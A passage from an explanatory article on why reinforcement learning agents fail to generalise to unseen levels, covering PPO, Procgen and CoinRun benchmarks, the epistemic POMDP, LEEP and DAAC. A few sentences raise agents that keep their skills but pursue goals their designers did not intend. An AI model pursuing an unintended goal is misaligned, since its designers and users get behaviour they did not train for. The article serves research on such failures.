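# Generalisation in reinforcement learning, and what AI safety researchers learned from it

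## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Agents trained this way have beaten expert human players at Go, poker and StarCraft. An agent generalises if it also does well in situations it did not encounter in training, and agents have been much less successful at this. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) observed that agents that have mastered ten levels of a video game often fail badly on the eleventh, although a person would move from one to the next without trouble.

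### How an agent learns

In a simple maze on a square grid, an agent starts in one cell and has to reach an exit in another. The *state* is everything that determines what can happen next: the layout of the walls, the position of the exit and the agent's own position. At each step the agent takes an *action*, moving up, down, left or right, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. The reward could be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 at every other step. An *episode* runs from the starting cell until the agent reaches the exit or runs out of time. Cobbe and colleagues built an environment much like this, RandomMazes, with mazes between 3 and 25 cells wide and a limit of 500 steps. Their agent saw only part of the state, a nine-by-nine patch of cells around itself, so it needed memory to explore well.

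The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, often with later reward discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, an exit twenty steps away is worth about 0.82 and an exit two hundred steps away about 0.13, so the agent gets a higher return by taking the short route. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. It normally gives each action a probability, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. Researchers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule for how each state leads to the next and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

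Learning is difficult because the reward arrives at the end. An agent that reaches the exit after forty moves can't directly tell which of them helped. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic predicts the return the agent can expect from its current state, and the actor can learn from these predictions long before the agent reaches the exit.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the actor-critic method that Cobbe and colleagues used. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to alternate between two phases: the agent first collects experience with its current policy, and the training program then makes several passes over that experience to adjust the networks. The adjustment depends on an estimate of each action's *advantage*, which is how much better things went than the critic had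 predicted. For a single step the calculation is

reward + γ × V(next state) − V(present state),

where V is the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 0.50 at a junction, the agent turns left, receives no reward, and arrives in a cell for which the critic predicts 0.70. With γ = 0.99 the advantage is 0.693 − 0.50, or about 0.19. Turning left went better than expected, so training raises its probability. (The full estimate also adds the same quantity for the steps that follow, with shrinking weights.)

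Large adjustments can wreck a policy, and PPO limits them. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. The actor's training maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where the clip function holds ρ between the two bounds. If the old policy turned left half the time and ε is 0.2, nothing is gained in that round by pushing the probability above 0.6. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot-control tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit at all the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random. The critic meanwhile learns by ordinary regression: in the version that *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) sets out, training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the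 discounted reward that actually followed.

All of this experience comes from the mazes the agent trained in. Neither the actor's objective nor the critic's has a term for other mazes, so a high return in training does not determine what the policy would do in them.

### Testing agents where they trained

In supervised learning, where a network learns to label examples, researchers routinely test the network on examples they held back from training. Deep reinforcement learning developed without this practice. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connect this with the field's formal set-up, which usually has no separate training and testing stages. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can in one environment, and researchers commonly reported its score in that same environment.

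The best-known benchmark, the Arcade Learning Environment, fitted the same pattern. It offers dozens of Atari 2600 games and was designed to measure general competence, in the sense of how well a single learning method could master many games. A researcher took one algorithm, gave it no information about particular games, let it learn each game from scratch and reported how well it played. An algorithm could be general in this sense even if each agent it produced could play only the game it had trained on, and perhaps only in the exact form used in training.

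That last possibility was real because the games were deterministic. Each began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which records the histories it has tried and repeats the best of them, occasionally taking a random action in search of something better. On the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, the deep learning method that had made the benchmark famous. The paper then introduced "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With this change, DQN's score fell to 3,123 and the Brute's fell to 308.

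Sticky actions expose an agent that has memorised a sequence of button presses, but they are much less useful against one that recognises the level from the screen and recalls what to do there. Zhang and colleagues tested for this kind of memorisation in mazes that contained objects with positive and negative rewards. In some training mazes, they randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward and kept the result fixed each time the maze was reused. At the highest level of randomisation, each object was as likely to be good as bad, so an agent could learn nothing in one maze that would help it in another. Agents with small training sets still came close to the maximum score, which they could only have done by memorising each maze. Neither sticky actions nor random starting positions reliably prevented or revealed this memorisation.

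*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) describes an agent that had even less information. It could see its own position in a maze, but not the walls or the exit. It trained with PPO on 128 such mazes and had a memory, so it could in principle have learned how to explore an unfamiliar maze. Instead it learned the routes through the training mazes, and on new mazes it never did better than the random policy it started with, which its training scores alone would not have shown.

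### Contexts, levels and the generalisation gap

To detect memorisation, researchers need many versions of one task and a record of which versions the agent has practised. The *contextual* Markov decision process, which Hallak and colleagues proposed in 2015, formalises this setup. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) built on it to give the field a common framework.

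A context is a value that selects one version of the environment. For generated mazes, it is the seed, the number the generator uses to produce the whole layout. For a simulated robot, it might be the friction coefficient of the floor. The environment draws a context from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode and, by definition, keeps it until the episode ends. The context can affect where the agent starts, how the world responds to its actions, what it sees and what earns reward. Only the set of available actions has to stay the same across contexts. With the context fixed, the environment is an ordinary Markov decision process. "Level" here means one such instance of the environment, such as a single maze.

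The agent may or may not be able to see the context. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context sets physical properties such as gravity and friction. The reward function stays the same, and the agent's observations do not state the context directly. Kirk and colleagues give a medical example in which each patient is a context. Patients react differently to the same treatment, and a doctor knows part of the reason from the patients' records. Treating a new patient well means generalising to a new context.

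With this in place, the experimenter chooses one set of contexts for training and another for testing. The *generalisation gap* of a policy is then

average return on training levels − average return on unseen test levels.

In the maze with a reward of 1 at the exit and no discounting, the average return is simply the share of mazes that the agent solves. Here are three invented agents:

| Agent | Return on training mazes | Return on test mazes | Generalisation gap |
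|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Agent C moves at random and finds the exit in one maze out of twenty, whether or not the maze was in its training set. Its generalisation gap is zero because it learned nothing from training. Agent A has the widest gap of the three but still performs best on mazes it has never seen.

For this reason Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents first by their return on test levels, with the gap as a supplementary measure. They think the gap is useful because benchmark games are very different from the tasks people eventually want these agents to do. Someone choosing a training method for a new task might prefer B's, since B's results in training are a better guide to what it will do afterwards. However, the size of the gap loses its meaning if the test levels are easier than the training levels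 or use a different reward scale.

The framework does not guarantee that an agent can generalise. In a set of mazes that each have a green door and a red door, the exit could be behind the green door in every training level and behind the red door in every test level, and no amount of training would reveal this. Kirk and colleagues argue that generalisation always requires some assumption about what the levels have in common, and that a change that improves generalisation under one assumption may harm it under another.

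### Where the test levels come from

The most common assumption is that training and test levels come from the same distribution. Procgen, OpenAI's suite of games with computer-generated levels, works this way. In the standard protocol, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 randomly chosen levels of a game and is then tested on levels from the game's full range. A fall in return shows that the agent learned things that were true of its 200 levels but not of the game as a whole. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on practically unlimited levels from one generator, so nearly every episode used a new level. Such an agent has no fixed set of levels to memorise, and its return during training is already a fair estimate of its return on test levels.

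Test levels are *out of distribution* when they come from a different distribution of levels than the one used in training. This happens when an agent trains in a simulator and then controls a real robot, since no simulator matches the real world exactly. The shift can be mild or severe, and it is easiest to control when the context is a set of physical quantities. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) trained agents on simulated bodies whose mass and damping were 0.5 or 1.5 times their usual values, and tested them at 1.0 and 2.0 times. The agents had to interpolate between their training conditions at 1.0 and extrapolate beyond them at 2.0. Kirk and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which each quantity takes a familiar value but the combination is new. For example, an agent that has seen slippery floors only in small mazes might be tested on a slippery floor in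 a large maze. Experimenters cannot run such tests when a seed is their only control, because they can choose how many levels to generate but not what changes between them. This is Kirk and colleagues' main criticism of benchmarks that rely on seeds alone.

In either kind of test, *zero-shot* means that the agent gets no further training on the new levels, including practice episodes, fine-tuning and any data gathered from them beforehand. An earlier benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games allowed a million steps of fine-tuning at test time. Zero-shot testing does allow an agent to adjust within a single episode. For example, a policy with a memory may detect that the floor is slippery and move more carefully. Kirk and colleagues defend the strict rule because learning by trial and error in the real world is often too slow or too dangerous, and even an agent that will keep learning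 after its release has to be reasonably good on the first day. An agent that never changes is also easier to check for safety, because every update would require a new inspection.

An out-of-distribution level can be easier than the training levels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games in ways that mostly made them easier. People who had practised the original games did better on the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games, while deep learning agents did worse on most of them. In the altered Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Agents did worse because they had learned to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. Blüml and colleagues call this misalignment because the agent had been choosing the right actions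 for the wrong reasons. That may be too strong a term for Pong, since the agent plays worse because it misjudges where the ball is, not because it has adopted a different goal.

An agent that fails on a new level may have lost its skills, as the Pong agents did, or it may still have them but use them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

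## How badly do agents do on levels they have not seen?

In 2018 several research groups began to measure this failure directly by training agents on one set of levels and testing them on another. Their results show how much worse agents do on unseen levels and how many training levels it takes to remove the difference. The groups recorded only return or the share of levels solved, so their results don't distinguish an agent that has lost its skills from one that uses them for the wrong goal.

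Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of their mazes, this time without flipping any rewards. The highest possible score was 2.1 per maze, and agents lost a point if they ran out of time. The best agents at every set size scored the full 2.1 on the mazes they had trained in, so their training scores did not show how well they would do on new ones. On new mazes of the simplest type, they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

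### CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues wanted a game that existing training methods could master given enough levels and time, so that failure on new levels would point to poor generalisation rather than a game that was too hard. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right (safety researchers later moved the coin). There are fixed and moving obstacles along the way, and touching one kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character takes the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. A good player needs between 50 and 500 steps. The level generator first picks one of three difficulty settings, which influences how long the level is and how often obstacles appear.

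The experiment compared nine agents. Eight had training sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, while the ninth had an unbounded supply and encountered about two million different levels. Each agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps and then played 10,000 test episodes zero-shot. Cobbe and colleagues ran the comparison five times with fresh training sets, and also ran a version in RandomMazes with memory added to the network. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents using IMPALA, the larger of two image-processing networks.

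| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, test | RandomMazes, training | RandomMazes, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| Unbounded | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them but failed on a third of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the gap between success rates on training levels and new ones fell below two percentage points. Mazes required far more training levels. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes still did 12 points worse in new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. Earlier work on transfer between levels had used much smaller training sets, which Cobbe and colleagues concluded were too small for good generalisation.

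### Sixteen games

CoinRun's results might have been specific to that game, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues combined it with fifteen others in a suite called Procgen, which OpenAI released in 2019. They described the suite in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks that guard a gem. In BigFish, a small fish grows by eating smaller fish and dies if it touches a larger one. All sixteen games use images of 64 by 64 pixels and the same 15 actions, so a single training program can handle the whole suite.

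The researchers trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on new ones, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The number of levels needed depends on the game. In NetHack, an old and complicated dungeon game, *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) found that the gap was already narrow when agents trained on 1,000 seeds.

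Training on so many sets takes a lot of computing, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended a single set of 500 levels for routine comparisons, near the size at which agents begin to generalise. The 200-level protocol uses easier levels and needs about 3 hours on a graphics processor per game instead of 24. With 500 levels, agents still did much worse on unseen levels than on training levels in most games. In a few games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on the training levels too.

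Points in one game are not comparable with points in another, so researchers usually convert them to a normalised score:

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R is the agent's average return, R_max is roughly the best return attainable, and R_min is the return of an agent trained with its view of the screen masked. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, R_max is 10 and R_min is 5, so an average return of 7.5 gives a normalised score of 0.5. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward, so an agent that can't see the screen still reaches it in about half of the levels. This makes the 66.6% in the table less impressive, though the comparison is loose because the 2018 version was easier and displayed the character's speed on the screen.

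Cobbe and colleagues also used Procgen to directly test the older practice of training and scoring an agent on the same levels in the same order, as in Atari games. They gave agents a fixed sequence of levels. Each episode began on the first level, success led to the next one, and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents learned to play the first several levels competently, and their scores rose steadily as they got further, though they seldom passed the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, the scores collapsed. The agents had learned almost nothing that worked on the game's levels in general, and someone watching only their training scores could not have distinguished this from real progress.

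### Why training scores can rise as levels are added

In many Procgen games, once the training set had passed a certain size, adding more levels raised the agent's score on the training levels themselves. In supervised learning, the training score usually falls as the training set grows, because the network has more to fit. The earlier CoinRun paper reported exact figures for the rise in training scores in a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, where the agent has to explore a large level and collect several coins. After two billion steps, the average returns were as follows.

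| Training levels | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Unbounded | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The agent with unlimited levels had far less practice on each one than the agent with 100, and still did better in training.

This is because a reinforcement learning agent has to reach a reward before it can learn what led to it, and on a difficult level an untrained agent may never do so. A supervised network, by contrast, receives the correct answer for every example, however hard. Cobbe and colleagues demonstrated the extreme case by training agents on a single, especially hard level in each of eight Procgen games. A single level should be easy to memorise, but after 200 million steps the average return was zero in all eight games because the agents never found any reward to learn from.

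A large set of levels includes both easy and hard ones. The agent learns basic skills in levels where reward is easy to reach, and those skills then help it reach reward in harder levels. Cobbe and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because nobody arranged the levels by difficulty. It only works if what the agent learns in one training level helps it in another, so a rise in the training score is itself a sign of generalisation. The dip at 1,600 levels would fit this account if that is too many levels to memorise and too few to teach general skills, but the experiment did not test this.

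### Levels from a different source

All of these tests drew new levels from the generator that produced the training levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues also tested agents on hand-designed levels. They began with a simple version of the game *Zelda*, in which the player must find a key and leave through a door. An agent trained on one hand-designed level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level, but on three of the other four it did worse than an agent pressing buttons at random.

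Training on generated levels helped, but some agents became too specialised in the generator's levels. In Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers, a program made the levels harder as the agent improved. The agent won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of the five hand-designed levels, which were comparably difficult. By contrast, an agent in Solarfox, a game about collecting gems, earned 63% of the maximum score on difficult generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the hand-designed ones, though this result comes from a single training run. A small gap between training and test performance on one generator's levels is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do on levels from other sources.

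*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) changed the physics rather than the layout of six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot walk. Each task had a default setting, a normal range around it and a more extreme range outside that. The walking robot's floor, for example, had a default friction of 0.8, a normal range of 0.5 to 1.1, and extreme values down to 0.2 and up to 1.4.

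PPO agents that trained and tested at the default settings succeeded in 78.2% of episodes. Those that trained and tested across the normal range succeeded in 70.6%. When the test settings lay outside those used in training, agents succeeded in 48.4% of episodes, averaged over three combinations of training and test ranges. The decline was much steeper for Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to travel 20 metres, where success fell from 85.5% to 39.7% and then 10.4%. Packer and colleagues picked the ranges by hand so that agents trained at the default settings would struggle in the normal range and fail in the extreme one, so these numbers aren't a general estimate of how much a change in physics matters. They do show that agents trained on varied settings handled more variation of the same kind fairly well and larger changes much less well.

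### Which kind of variation defeats the agent?

Packer and colleagues could say which quantity they had changed, but Procgen's original design does not allow this because one seed determines the whole level. If an agent fails on a new level of Heist, the cause could be a larger maze, an unfamiliar arrangement of keys or a background it has never seen. Kirk and colleagues point out that measuring the effect of any one factor would mean labelling the generated levels or taking the generator apart. Without that work, researchers have no good way to tell whether a new method has fixed a specific weakness.

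Designing every level by hand would also be a problem, because it is hard to produce enough variety that way. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine generated levels with manual control. In MiniHack, which builds on NetHack, researchers specify as much of a level as the experiment requires and a generator fills in the rest. Obstacle Tower generates the layout of its floors but lets researchers control their appearance. Researchers can therefore choose how much the test levels differ from the training levels. Kirk and colleagues expect agents to cope best with values between familiar ones, such as medium friction after training on low and high friction. They expect the worst results when an agent meets a category absent from training, such as a new game mode.

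*C-Procgen* (2023) adds adjustable settings to all sixteen Procgen games, with almost no loss of speed. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Procgen-HD, which changes the image resolution but keeps the same rules, levels and rewards. At the usual 64 pixels, it can be hard to tell which way the player's fish is facing in BigFish. Sharper images helped most in games with small or distant objects, so some failures on new levels happen because the agent cannot make out what is on the screen. The best result came with a modified network, which scored 28% higher than the standard one when each used its best resolution. That figure therefore combines the effects of the resolution and the network.

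The same concern applies outside games, for example to agents that manage communication networks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to test these agents on entire scenarios held out of training, such as link failures or days of heavy traffic, as well as on new random seeds. A new seed produces another ordinary day, and an agent that handles ordinary days well may still fail when a link goes down.

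### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Procgen largely in its original form. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for instance, follows the 200-level protocol. Under the same protocol, on the benchmark's easy setting, Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, raised the average normalised test score across the sixteen games from 0.42 to 0.64 by using a larger network that sees several past frames. They judged this to match or exceed the best earlier methods. The best attainable play would score 1, so their agents still fell short by more than a third.

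An average also conceals large differences between games. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Maze and Heist as the hardest games in the suite for generalisation, and notes that for a long time new methods barely improved on a random walk. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, checked this by measuring how well random play does on exactly the levels used to evaluate the agents. In Heist, after 25 million steps of training, the averages were:

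| | Trained agents | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| 200 training levels | 6.94 | 3.54 |
| 100 unseen levels | 3.00 | 3.15 |

The agents played their training levels fairly well, but their scores on new levels were indistinguishable from random play. Agents trained for only 8 million steps scored 4.42 on the training levels and 2.88 on the unseen ones. The longer runs, which also used more copies of the game in parallel, raised the training score a great deal and the test score hardly at all. Their gap of 3.94 points between training and test scores does not by itself show that no skill carried over.

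Keshari also found that test scores can depend heavily on how the tester turns a policy into actions. The tester can draw an action according to the policy's probabilities, as happens in training, or always take the most probable one. In Miner, where the player digs for diamonds, agents averaged 5.93 on unseen levels when they drew their actions and 0.60 when they always took the most probable one. Random play averaged 1.17. Always taking the most probable action may have scored below random play because an agent without randomness can repeat a useless move until time runs out, while a random player eventually gets out of the same spot. Keshari also checked the released code of eleven earlier Procgen projects that tested on unseen levels. All of them drew actions from the policy when testing agents of this kind, but in nine the programmers had not explicitly chosen to.

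Most of Keshari's agents trained for about a third of the standard time and scored lower than agents usually do, so their scores are weak evidence of the best that current methods can achieve. The agents still clearly beat random play on unseen levels in five of the eight games tested. The short training does not seem to explain the finding for Heist, because it persisted at 25 million steps and the original Procgen agents also ended close to random play on that game's easy levels.

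Hand-designed puzzles remain difficult too. In the puzzle game *Sokoban*, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one permanently stuck. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) includes a zero-shot test on small Sokoban levels made by people. Agents trained by domain randomisation, which samples levels at random from a fixed distribution, solved none of a dozen such levels in any attempt. Agents trained with a method that selects practice levels more carefully solved the first level every time and all but one of the others at least some of the time. Because these are only test results, the agents that solved nothing may never have learned the game at all.

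## Why is generalising harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning?

Networks trained on labelled examples also make more mistakes on new examples than on familiar ones, but as long as both come from the same source, the network that does best in training usually does well on new ones too. The same approach applied to game levels produced agents that failed a third of new CoinRun levels and played new levels of Heist no better than chance. This is partly because a mistake can do more harm in a task with many steps, and training gives the agent little practice in recovering from one. Researchers have also suggested that agents make more mistakes because of what the critic has to predict, what is on the screen, how the training data change and which states the agent visits.

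### How a fully visible task becomes partly hidden

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of one enclosure after another, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the otters' enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so training for the highest return teaches it to use the map. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to look through the windows, but nothing in training favours that strategy.

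The map contains everything the robot needs, so the task is formally fully observable. But several ways of reading maps fit the training zoos equally well and give different answers for new ones, and the robot can't know which is right. So it is as uncertain about where the otters are in a new zoo as if part of the map were covered.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this with Bayesian probability. Let M be a possible environment, meaning the whole game with all its levels, and let D be the evidence from the training levels. The posterior P(M | D) is the probability of each M given that evidence. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a task in which the agent sees only part of the state. In the *epistemic POMDP*, each episode begins by drawing one M from the posterior. The agent then plays in M and sees its ordinary states, but is never told which M it is in. The expected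 return of a policy π in this process is

J(π) = the average of J_M(π) over environments M drawn from P(M | D),

where J_M(π) is the policy's expected return in M. If the prior probabilities were right, this average is exactly the return to expect at test time. The best policy for new levels is therefore the best policy for a partly hidden task.

A fully visible task always has an optimal policy that takes the same action every time the agent is in a given state. In a partly hidden task, a failed action is evidence about which environment the agent is in, so the best policy generally uses memory. Without memory, the best policy may have to choose actions partly at random.

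To test this, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a reinforcement learning task. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and picks one of ten labels. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess earns a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, for up to 20 steps. They trained DQN, which estimates the return of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, on 10,000 pictures. Before training, they filled its store of past experience with the result of every label for every training picture, so poor exploration could not explain a failure.

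DQN learned to give each picture one fixed label. When that label was wrong for a new picture, it repeated the mistake until time ran out. Two variants matched DQN in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least probable.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures.

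| What the agent does after a wrong first guess | Average cost per picture |
|---|---|
| Repeats the same label | 2.0 |
| Guesses at random among all ten labels | 0.88 |
| Tries the other nine at random, without repeats | 0.5 |

An agent that keeps repeating a wrong label loses 20 points on one picture in ten, or 2 points per picture on average. An agent that never repeats a label loses 1 point for its wrong first guess and an average of 4 more before it finds the right label. It therefore loses about 5 points on one picture in ten, or 0.5 points per picture. A supervised test allows only one guess per picture, so all three agents would have the same accuracy, 90%.

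Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy for an agent without memory or a time limit chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If two labels have chances of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent should pick the first two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time. It then makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1.0 if it picks them 80% and 20% of the time.

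The randomness also has to be in the right places. In another of their examples, a prize lies at either the far left or the far right of a branching tree, and any other endpoint sends the agent back to the top. The best policy without memory picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to it. An agent with a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at each of twenty later forks would reach the end of its chosen side in only 12% of attempts. Standard training often includes a bonus for randomness, but the bonus doesn't depend on what the agent is uncertain about.

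Keshari (2026) found that agents in Miner did far worse on unseen levels if they always took their most probable action. This suggests that acting without randomness can hurt performance in practice too, but Keshari did not measure whether the policies were more random where the agents knew less.

Ghosh and colleagues' argument concerns the consequences of mistakes and does not explain why a network misreads a new map. It also does not apply if a single policy is optimal in every environment that is possible under the posterior, because the agent then doesn't need to know which one it is in.

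### Training several policies to represent uncertainty

Nobody can compute the posterior over all possible versions of a video game. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP ("linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP"), which trains four policies together, each on its own random sample of the training levels, with some overlap between samples. Each policy learns with PPO and is penalised for departing from a combined policy. LEEP forms the combined policy by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

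Suppose one policy gives left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1, while another gives left 0.2 and right 0.8. The maximum is 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so after normalising, the combined policy goes left 53% of the time and right 47%. If both policies had given left 0.9, the combined policy would have gone left 90% of the time. The agent therefore acts decisively where its policies agree and tries different actions where they don't.

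Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, gives the returns on test levels after 25 million steps:

| Game | PPO | PPO with a level recogniser | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| BigFish | 3.89 | 2.74 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.69 |

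The gain in Maze is clear. LEEP's score in Heist is less impressive, because Keshari measured 3.15 for random play on a different sample of unseen levels. The difference in BigFish is well within the variation between runs. The Dodgeball scores are tied in these figures, although the 2021 paper, which plots returns throughout training, reports a clear gain. In a harder version of Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below the untrained policy's, but LEEP avoided this decline.

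The middle column shows whether memory is enough. Rahme added a network that identified the training level from the episode so far with over 99% accuracy, and passed what it had learned to the policy. This didn't help, because an agent that can recognise every training level faces no uncertainty in training, so training doesn't teach it to handle uncertainty. The agent in *Explore to Generalize* that could not see the maze walls also had a memory, and used it to learn routes.

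Rahme also varied the number of policies in Maze. The test return was 5.11 with one policy, 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight. Without the penalty, four policies reached about 5.8. The penalty and the number of policies therefore both affect the test return. This does not prove that LEEP works by representing uncertainty, because combining several policies might also help simply by averaging out their individual errors.

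### Why predicting return rewards recognising levels

An agent can need more information to predict its return than to choose the right action. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from the Procgen game Ninja, where the goal always lies to the right and is worth 10 points. Two levels open with the same layout in different colours, and in both the agent should move right. A PPO agent finishes the first in 24 steps and the second in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the critic should predict a return of 7.9 for the first opening screen and 6.1 for the second.

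The layout doesn't show how long the level is, so the critic can only get both predictions right by recognising the level, for instance from its black or blue background. The actor and critic usually share most of one network, so the features the critic uses to recognise levels also affect the actor's choices, and they can mislead it on a new level. An ordinary image classifier has no second task that pushes it to learn such features.

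Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this in the critic's predictions. In one Ninja level, the predictions of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line during the episode, as if they depended on the number of steps left, while those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. They also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels, and the agents trained on more levels had higher test scores and less accurate critics. This is weak evidence that the critic's accuracy affects generalisation, since adding levels could make returns harder to predict and separately improve generalisation.

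Separate networks for the actor and critic don't solve the problem on their own. The actor then learns poorly even on the training levels, because its own training signal is sparse and noisy and it normally relies on the critic's signal to learn useful features. In DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus replaced the critic's signal by training the actor's network to predict the advantage of each action, while a separate network predicts the return. The advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour in the same state, so it should depend much less on how much of the level remains.

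On four games, DAAC did better on test levels than two variants of it. One variant had a separate critic but still trained the actor's network to predict return. The other predicted the advantage but kept the return prediction in the same network. The results suggest that the return-prediction signal was harmful and that a better critic was not the whole explanation. This comparison comes closer than most of the evidence to isolating a cause in a full game, but DAAC also did better on the training levels, so some of its gain may come from learning the game better.

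A further version, IDAAC, is designed to remove information about the remaining steps from the actor's features. Another network is trained to predict which of two screens from the same episode came first, using the actor's features for each, while the actor's network is trained to make that prediction impossible. The table shows average scores over all sixteen Procgen games, with PPO's score on the same kind of level set to 100. Phasic policy gradient is an earlier method that also separates the actor's network from the one that predicts returns, but it still uses return predictions to train the actor's network.

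| Method | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| Phasic policy gradient | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Phasic policy gradient does best in training and worst of the three on new levels, as the explanation predicts. The difference between DAAC and IDAAC is small compared with the variation between runs. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theory of why predicting the advantage helps. They expect the largest gains in games where the agent sees only part of the level and levels vary in length.

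### Relying on the wrong parts of the screen

Recognising a level by its background is one example of what Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) call observational overfitting, in which an agent relies on something it sees that has no effect on how the game works. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* reports a case in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent earned reward for moving right. Maps of which pixels most influenced its choices highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds. As the character advances, the timer goes up and the clouds drift backwards, so the agent can use both to tell how far it has got in a familiar level.

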